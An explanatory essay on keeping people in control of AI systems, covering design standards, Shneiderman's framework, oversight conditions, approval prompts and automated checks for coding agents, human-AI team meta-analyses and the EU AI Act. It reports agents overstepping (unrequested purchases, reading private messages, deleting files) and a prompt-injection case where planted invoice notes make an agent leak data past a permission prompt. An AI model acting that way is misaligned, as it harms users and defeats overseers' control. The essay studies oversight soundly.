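# Human-centred design of AI: the changes in policy, business, research and education that would keep people in control

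## What human-centred design of AI means and why it depends on institutions

Human-centred design means studying users and their work, setting requirements from that study, and repeatedly testing designs with users. It is part of ergonomics, and designers have long applied it to ordinary products such as cash machines and office software. Applying it to artificial intelligence is harder, because people must remain able to understand, direct and stop systems that do part of the work by themselves. Human-centred AI is the view that AI should extend people's abilities and leave them in charge, even when it automates a great deal. The person most closely associated with this view is Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland.

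Human control means a person's ability to know what a system is doing and to direct, change or stop it in time. A good interface helps, but much of that ability depends on things its designer doesn't decide, such as how many cases an employee must clear in a day or what happens to one who overrules the software. Legislators, employers, research funders and teachers have more say over these.

### The design cycle

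The usual reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025. The standard sets out four activities that a project team repeats. It uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers people who are affected by a system but do not use it.

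Suppose a software company sells a university a tool that scores applications and recommends whom to admit. (The case and its figures are invented.) The company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The university is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

The team first studies the context of use, which ISO defines as the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment. It observes the admissions office and finds that twelve officers read 9,000 applications in six weeks. Working seven hours a day, each officer has about 17 minutes per application. The team also talks to applicants, who won't use the software but have the most to lose from it.

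The requirements come next. An officer must be able to see which parts of an application produced the score, and to set the score aside without asking permission. An applicant must be able to get a reason and a second reading.

The team then sketches designs on paper before building working prototypes. One version shows the score as soon as the officer opens the file, while another hides it until the officer has written a provisional view.

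Finally, the team evaluates both versions with real officers. It runs a seeded-error test, which mixes known errors into normal work and counts how many of them people catch. Officers catch 11 of 40 wrongly scored files with the first version and 26 with the second. The 29 errors missed with the first version are a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The team therefore drops that version, revises the second and tests again. ISO treats this repetition as unavoidable because many needs emerge only when users see a possible solution. The team continues monitoring after launch.

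The standard has limits that matter for AI. ISO wrote it for people who manage design projects, and it does not cover health or safety in detail. It also works best for custom-made systems, where the buying organisation can shape the design and have its own staff test the system. A provider that sells one scoring tool to fifty universities will test it with stand-ins for most of its users, and working conditions at each university will differ from those in the test.

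### Automation and control as two separate scales

For decades engineers pictured automation as a single scale from full human control to full computer control. The best-known version is a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0 to 5, the driver also gives up some control at each step.

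Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the single line between human control and automation with two axes, one for each, and admitted that his own textbook had once used the line. His plainest example of a product high on both is the phone camera. The software sets the aperture and compensates for shaking hands and bad light. The user previews the picture, frames it, chooses when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus if the software has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

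Devices for giving morphine in hospital illustrate all four combinations of automation and human control. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that picks doses from body sensors has more automation but still gives little control, and its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger in the patient's hand gives control with little automation, and needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to adjust the dose, explains the limits to the patient, and links hundreds of pumps to a control centre where staff watch for failures and review the records. This design requires funding and staff as well as a better pump.

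Designers should not always aim for high levels of both automation and human control. An airbag inflates too quickly for a person to control it, while someone practising the piano wants to play it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and too much human control, as when a drunk driver can start a car because it has no breathalyser lock.

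Human control is difficult when AI acts faster than people can respond. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that can destabilise a market before any trader reacts, so the trader's authority has no practical effect. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) partly answers this problem by asking over what period a person has control. For an airliner, automatic systems run the engines by the millisecond, pilots fly by the minute, ground controllers and airline managers adjust plans by the hour, and managers schedule maintenance by the week. The framework therefore still works in many fast-moving cases, though control over longer periods is little use to people who are harmed before anyone can intervene.

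There is no agreed test for the control axis. The old list can at least sort real products, because an inspector can check whether software waits for approval. Shneiderman leaves objective measures to future research, along with the loss of skill and drop in vigilance that come when people act less often. His 2022 book offered a scale for trustworthiness, but Killoran and Park (2024), in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, doubted the scale's usefulness because items such as "fairness was tested" are subjective and could become a superficial way to justify a product.

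The examples also favour the theory. A photographer sees a bad picture at once and takes another, while an admissions officer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The camera shows that more automation need not mean less control, but the makers of a particular AI product still have to demonstrate that it combines automation with control.

### The 1997 debates

Cameras had already come up in Shneiderman's debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences in early 1997, where the example suited his argument less well. The transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), is still worth reading because it contains most of today's arguments over AI agents.

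Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see results immediately and can undo what they did. He argued that people who can predict a system will take responsibility for what they do with it. He showed a chart that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days each had waited for a treatment plan. Viewers could see at once how many cases had passed the 25-day limit, as well as odd lines of points that turned out to be drug arrests made on a single day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. He also disliked words like "intelligent" and "autonomous" because he thought they led designers to neglect the interface and let people blame the computer.

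Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else. She said that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that its new users had little training, and that people with too much to do have always delegated. One of her group's agents would sell a second-hand CD for its owner within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. When critics objected that agents take away control, she answered that some loss is fine and that she would not want to repair her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface.

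They disagreed less than the billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive software could work out of sight as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes thought they disagreed partly because he had in mind professionals with well-ordered data, while she was thinking of untrained users of the web. When a questioner raised cockpits and medical systems, she said she had kept to tasks where mistakes do little harm, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build.

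Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with Shneiderman's camera, whose autofocus Maes had called a sort of agent. He did not know that the camera focused on the centre of the frame, so in nearly all his pictures the background poster was sharp and the speakers were blurred. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design with poor feedback.

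Maes's restriction to low-stakes mistakes no longer holds. Today's AI agents plan and take a series of actions with software tools, and some of those actions are irreversible. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products sold as agents and watched 31 people use two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a three-day holiday. Participants mostly finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but they struggled with products whose abilities did not match their expectations and with more messages than they could usefully follow. The participants were all new to agents, and the products have since changed, so the study cannot show how common these problems are now. It does show that two commercial products reached the public without the understanding and control Maes had asked for. Shome and colleagues list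 how to keep users in control as an open question.

### What a person needs in order to control a system

To control a system, a person needs information about what it is doing, enough understanding to interpret that information, the power to intervene, time, and a reason to act. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm, and an overseer is a person assigned to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four similar conditions hold: causal power (an available action would make a difference), epistemic access (the overseer knows enough about the situation), self-control (the overseer can choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to reduce the risk). Information and understanding are part of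 epistemic access. Time matters mostly for self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the job.

In the admissions office example, the screen can show why a file got its score. It can show how often the tool misjudges applicants from small rural schools only if the provider has measured this and shared the results, which a law or purchase contract may have to require. Officers also need to be taught what a score leaves out. Research is still needed on whether explanations and training improve their decisions, as Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent results so far.

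An overseer has the power to intervene only if their actions take effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If the admissions committee never reads the officers' objections, the override box is a pseudo-option, and only the university's management can change that. People seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice.

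Now suppose the university decides that the tool has paid for itself and cuts the number of officers from twelve to four. Each officer's load rises from 25 files a day to 75, and the time for each file falls from 17 minutes to under six. The interface hasn't changed, but the officers who caught 26 of the 40 errors in the seeded-error test had three times as long to look, so that result no longer shows how well the office catches errors.

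Designers have the least control over whether the people overseeing an AI system have a reason to act. If officers must justify every override but never an acceptance, it is easier to agree with the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely. Employers and the law determine pay, targets and protection from reprisal.

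The four conditions come from argument, and no trial has shown how many errors they help overseers catch, so an overseer who meets all of them may still do poorly. Sterz and colleagues report that critics find little evidence that people and AI systems together reliably decide better than either alone. Critics also find it odd to ask people to supervise a machine that an organisation bought because it expected better decisions than theirs. But Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators did catch the machine's errors. The conditions are most useful for diagnosing failures of control, because they help identify what was missing and who could have supplied it.

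### Shneiderman's recommendations and his call to institutions

Shneiderman reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) listed 15 recommendations at three levels. In 2021, he explained them in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, along with the objections he expected.

| Level and aim | Recommendations | Objections he reports |
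|---|---|---|
| Team: reliable systems | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools<br>2. Software engineering workflows suited to machine learning<br>3. Verification and validation testing<br>4. Bias testing<br>5. Explainable user interfaces | Innovation moves too fast for teams to afford these |
| Organisation: safety culture | 6. Leadership commitment to safety<br>7. Hiring and training for safety<br>8. Reporting of failures and near misses (failures that could have caused harm but did not)<br>9. Internal review boards<br>10. Alignment with industry standards | Deadlines, budgets and competition will make the commitment modest and brief |
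| Industry: independent oversight | 11. Government regulation<br>12. External audits by accounting firms<br>13. Insurance against AI failures<br>14. Pressure and ideas from civil society groups<br>15. Professional bodies and research institutes | Regulation limits innovation; industry insiders dominate professional bodies |

Of the fifteen recommendations, only the fifth is directly about what a user sees, and the rest concern how organisations build, check, insure and regulate the system.

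Shneiderman offered the list to start discussions that might lead to validated practices, and he supports it mostly by analogy with flight recorders, hospital review boards and building codes. He also gives an example from AI, in which the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years. That pressure came from outside the companies, which fits his worry about the organisational level, where he thought firms might take years to commit seriously to safety. In the meantime, he proposed annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight.

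Standards bodies have started to shift their attention from design projects to the organisations around them. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2026), part 222 of the same series, helps organisations assess their own human-centred design. *Human-centred organization* (2026), a draft international standard listed by the German standards institute DIN, covers the wider subject. Self-assessment still falls short of the outside check in the table's last row.

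Also in 2021, Shneiderman took the argument to a policy audience in "Human-Centered AI", an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. By then, governments, companies and others had produced more than 400 reports on responsible AI. He wrote that principles such as transparency were fine, but software engineers also needed specific guidelines, clear examples and criteria for knowing when they had done a good job.

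He asked policymakers to strengthen existing agencies so that they could investigate serious failures in the industries they oversee, which he thought more realistic than creating a national algorithm safety board. If social media companies refused to give users more control over what they see, regulation or new legislation could require it. Companies should hire risk assessors, pay for safety and training, and report all failures and near misses. The US National Science Foundation should favour funding projects that take human-centred design seriously. Educators should teach AI students its methods, along with some humanities and social science.

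He answered the complaint that regulation slows innovation by pointing to cars and medicines, where safety rules accompanied new technology and commercial success. These examples are good evidence that regulation does not always stifle an industry. They are weaker evidence about any particular rule for AI, because its costs and effects would depend on how legislators wrote it.

*Issues in Science and Technology* printed two responses that spring under the title "Maintaining Control Over AI". Both were friendly, and neither questioned whether people can control AI systems in practice. Katina Michael, Roba Abbas and Jeremy Pitt wanted to go further, from "humans first" to "human values first", and to involve affected communities in the design. They drew up ten pledges for designers, six for stakeholders and ten for regulators. Most are promises of good conduct that nobody could check, although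 one commits regulators to introducing enforceable technical standards and laws.

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out that more than 50 countries had endorsed international principles calling for human-centric AI, but few had looked at how to measure whether they were following them. He wanted organisations to carry out a formal impact assessment before deploying a system that affects people's opportunities, for example in hiring or education, and to report publicly so that outsiders could judge. He cited wiretapping as a precedent. When the US Congress first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual reports on how well the technique worked. Fifty years later, police agencies, congressional committees and the public were still using those reports.

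## Choosing which decisions people control, and at what point

The wiretap reports gave Congress some control over surveillance through yearly totals, long after each recording had ended. A person using an AI agent can step in much sooner. The six points for doing so are setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan, approving single actions, watching and interrupting, reviewing the result, and reviewing totals over many tasks. Each takes time, and nobody has enough time to do all six for every task.

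*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it matters which decisions people control, and when. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, it asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved this auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself gives no reason to refuse. A limit on which data may leave the company could have stopped the leak, and so could a person who saw the agent copying the rows.

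### Limits and plans

In July and August 2025, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) sort this work into four forms: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, and nearly all used agents several times a week, so the interviews are better evidence of what supervision involves than of how common each practice is.

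People can control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. These limits take time to write and then work without supervision, but they stop only the harms somebody anticipated. Some of the developers spent a lot of time on them, while one used the default settings and had never really looked into changing them.

People who don't write software may find it hard to commit to a limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a scripted day in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group reviewed only ten actions, after a model let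 eight harmless ones through, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only about 40%.

The rules failed because most of them left the decision for later, and a limit protects people only if they are willing to say no in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without interrupting anyone. Yan recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison between groups, but the counts for each rule don't depend on that comparison.

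Agreeing on a plan with an agent catches a different kind of mistake, where the agent has misunderstood the job. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted plans with their agents and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, partly to avoid repairs later. Spelling things out took effort, and several developers found it hard to know how much to tell an agent. Agreeing on a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Some developers checked the plan instead of the work, assuming the two would match.

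### Approving single actions

An approval prompt asks a person to allow one action before an agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company ran to decide whether its coding agent, Claude Code, should keep using these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

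Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automated check, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic counted 800 commands that the check stopped but a tester approved, and 6 that the check allowed but a tester rejected. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

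| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). An organisation that already has the check would stop six more by also making someone read every prompt, while one that relies on prompts would stop 800 more by adding the check. If the two missed commands independently, people should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 that the check missed. They caught six, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

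These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and published them to explain why it was changing the default. Its testers worked in a specially built environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may read more closely when a mistake would wipe out their own work. The article also doesn't report how often people and the check blocked harmless actions. A fair comparison needs those rates, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

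Other sources fill part of that gap, though on different tasks. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Hossain and colleagues measured both errors in people, asking 80 unpaid volunteers to judge six harmful and six harmless requests each. With a plain prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests and refused 8.3% of the harmless ones. A redesigned screen put the user's original instruction next to the action and linked the attachment to the data it came from. With it, they approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and refused 14.2% of the harmless ones, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

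Better prompts can help, but they take more time and lead to more unnecessary refusals. Much of the improvement came from showing more information, since a plain log of past events already brought harmful approvals down to 32.5%. Neither the log nor the redesigned screen did well when the harm depended on a chain of steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

The volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests even with the plain prompt, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, but a likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while the testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Real work looks more like what the testers faced. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests; 47.7% said they read them carefully, and 33.6% admitted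 they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, people had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates don't measure how many errors people catch, because most prompts concern safe commands and people may reject a sound plan out of preference. Still, a plan is easier to object to because it comes once and describes the whole job in words the user can dispute, whereas prompts come repeatedly and each shows a single line of code.

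Approval prompts should therefore be used sparingly, and are best kept for actions that nobody can undo, which may be rare. Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million agent actions, and it judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, typically actions like sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before those actions would interrupt its user eight times in a thousand actions. The prompt would have to show why an action could do harm, because sending report.csv, as in the invoice leak, is irreversible but looks harmless.

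### Watching, and reviewing afterwards

The classification comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people used Claude Code and other agents built on its models. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

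Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Nearly all the Claude Code data concerns software, where people can run the result to see if it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

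People who watch an agent work can catch it going wrong before it does much damage, but watching takes up the attention that the agent was supposed to free. Most of Microsoft's interviewees rarely watched, perhaps because they gave their agents short tasks. Those who did tended to glance at the log or notice that a run was taking too long. One interviewee had to stop an agent and start again because correcting it midway didn't work. In the larger survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents during a task.

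Scheduled checks are a compromise between constant watching and checking only at the end. If an agent makes a mistake at step 8 of a 30-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 23 steps. With a check after every tenth step, it redoes three, but the user has to make two extra checks. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), confirming every step was unpopular, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." The paper's model places checks to minimise the expected total time spent confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In a later test with 48 people, checks at the chosen points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

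Human steering can improve an agent's work as well as prevent harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents did better with a person guiding them than when they worked alone. Those results come from particular generations of agents, and the benefit may shrink as agents improve.

When most people talk about checking an AI's work, they mean reviewing the finished result. This takes less effort than watching the AI work and can catch any mistake that shows in the product, but it comes too late for an email that has already gone out. People also overrate how well they do it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a hidden defect. The code still passed the automatic tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed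 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had found the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Seeing the agent fail openly also made people more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, but the result fits the decline among Anthropic's testers and suggests that a reviewer who has just seen a run of good work is less likely to catch a defect.

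Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated a passed test as proof that the code was right, the same shortcut that the hidden defects exploited. Developers also skimmed, and tended to trust the agent most in programming languages they didn't know. The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the amount of work, which seems fair, but employers therefore cannot assume that a completed review was thorough.

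Some failures don't show in any single case. For example, if the admissions tool misjudges applicants from small rural schools, only a count of a whole year's decisions would reveal it. Reviewing totals requires good records and someone with time to study them, and it doesn't help the people already harmed by the first year's decisions.

For example, Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the automated check replaced it. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. But nobody answering prompts one at a time could have noticed this pattern, or that their own attention was fading after the fiftieth prompt.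 That August, Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team users, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether human control makes decisions worse

People can add mistakes as well as fail to catch them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

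The average matters less than whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. People scored 81% at telling birds apart in pictures and the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI scored 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

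Most of those experiments predate today's models, so the same researchers repeated the analysis with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find and code new studies as they appear. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, nearly all new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second point. The uncertainty ranges for the earlier estimate of −0.23 and the new one of −0.35 overlap, so this isn't good evidence that the loss is growing.

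The objection to human control is that as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, giving a person the final say on those tasks will tend to make decisions worse. If a hospital or bank still insists on human control, the resulting errors harm its patients or customers.

This is a serious argument when applied to the arrangement that researchers have mostly tested, in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision. Over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way. The pooled results don't measure another kind of control, in which people set the limits, agree the plan or study the totals, and leave single cases to the machine. In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a lead for new experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed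 in other ways.

The usual reply is that control has purposes besides accuracy. Someone must be able to answer for a decision, and the person it affects must be able to contest it. In the Microsoft research, one developer reported reading and approving every line an agent writes, because colleagues in meetings rely on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Accuracy also can't be measured without an agreed right answer. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, but a university has to decide what it wants from its students before anyone can judge how accurately it selects them.

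The reply is right about the purposes, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each decision. An employee who stops only one in twenty dangerous commands is no real check on the system, and gives the organisation someone to blame. A person can also hear an appeal without having made the original decision.

The hotel reviews show how that might work. On 1,000 reviews, the AI alone makes 270 mistakes, and there are 310 if people have the last word. The remaining figures, which are invented, illustrate a third arrangement, in which the AI decides and writers can appeal. Half of the 270 mistakes, 135, are genuine reviews that the site has taken down. The writers of 54 of them appeal, and staff who have time to look properly restore 43. Staff also wrongly restore 10 fakes on appeal. That leaves 237 mistakes, fewer than under either of the other arrangements, and anyone who felt wronged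 could reach a person. But 92 genuine reviews stay down, mostly because their writers never appealed, and appeals would never expose the fakes that the AI let through. Only a review of totals, with a sample of cases checked from scratch, could find those.

Accuracy and accountability conflict less if organisations let AI make routine decisions and give people the power to correct them. They still conflict where an appeal would come too late to help, as with a wrong dose of medicine. In those cases, someone has to judge whether having a person at the bedside who can refuse is worth more errors overall, which a meta-analysis cannot settle.

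### A procedure for deciding

An organisation can make this choice by taking the following steps in order. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and it draws on studies of quite different tasks.

1. Say what counts as a mistake, whom it would hurt and how anyone would find out. If nobody can tell good decisions from bad ones, do not use AI to make them.
2. Run people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same past cases, at the pace of real work. Count harmless cases blocked as well as harmful ones let through. If neither arrangement with AI beats people alone on the mistakes that matter most, do not use it.
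3. List the actions that nobody could undo. Forbid those the task doesn't need. Require approval for the rest, with a prompt that shows the original instruction and where the material came from.
4. For everything else, pick the latest point at which someone could still put a mistake right cheaply, whether that is the plan, a midpoint check or the finished result. Run a seeded-error test there. If people miss most of the errors, give them fewer cases, put an automated check in front of them or move the point. If nothing works and the harm would be serious, do not use AI.
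5. If AI alone makes fewer serious mistakes than the combination, and the people affected can learn of a decision and get someone to change it in time, automate it fully and keep the appeals. The law may rule this out, as the EU's duty of human oversight can for sensitive uses such as hiring.
6. Review the totals, and set a date for repeating the comparison. A new model or a heavier workload can change the answer.

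Under this approach, a spam filter is fully automated because it does the job better than any person and users can recover lost messages from the spam folder. The invoice agent needs a firm rule against sending anything built from raw rows, and one well-designed prompt to the user before it sends the email. Its arithmetic needs only a check at the end.

The university's admissions tool does badly at the first step of this procedure. The university rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, so it cannot count how many the tool wrongly rejected. It should therefore not let the tool reject or rank applicants. It could still use AI to spot missing documents, because an officer can confirm in a minute that a document is missing and the applicant can then supply it.

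## Writing a legal duty of human control

Before using an AI system, an organisation can test where people should step in, but this is voluntary and its competitors can skip it. Legislators can make human control compulsory for all of them. They have to decide which uses the duty covers, whether it binds the provider or the deployer, whether a person acts before a decision takes effect or on appeal, whether the law prescribes a process or a result, and who enforces it.

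The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main example because it deals with all of these choices in detail. Its human oversight duties do not apply yet. The first were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before.

### Which uses the law covers

The AI Act places its oversight duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. The university's admissions tool would count because it helps determine who gets access to education. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

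A list of high-risk uses lets most companies find out quickly whether the law applies to them, but it misses harmful uses that are not on it. A coding agent that deletes its user's files is not high-risk unless someone uses it in a listed area. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a system does not become high-risk because its design encourages people to over-rely on it.

Providers can take a system off the list themselves by concluding that it poses no significant risk. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

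Other laws apply according to a decision's effect on a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in any field. It therefore covers uses that nobody foresaw. However, each organisation has to judge how significant its own decisions are and has an incentive to judge them minor.

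### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
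- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure

Overseers have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access when they understand the system and can interpret its output, and causal power when they can override and stop it. Nothing on the list gives them enough time or a reason to act.

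Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. A bank could let software score loan applications while staff check samples and totals, as long as this suits the risks and staff can still reverse any score. But the bank must assign someone to oversee the software.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

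The second person adds less when both people make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about four of the same matches, but if both wrongly confirm the same 20, the second checker adds nothing. Some overlap is likely, since the dangerous commands that the automated check missed in Anthropic's test were probably harder for people too. Hiding the first checker's answer from the second should help.

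The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. In these areas, a false match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

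The word "support" could cover working conditions, but the Act doesn't define it. The university that cut its admissions staff could argue it had met Article 26(2) because the remaining officers were trained and had written authority to override the tool. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee the tool properly at the pace the officers now have to keep. The Act sets no maximum workload, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so it's hard to predict which argument would succeed.

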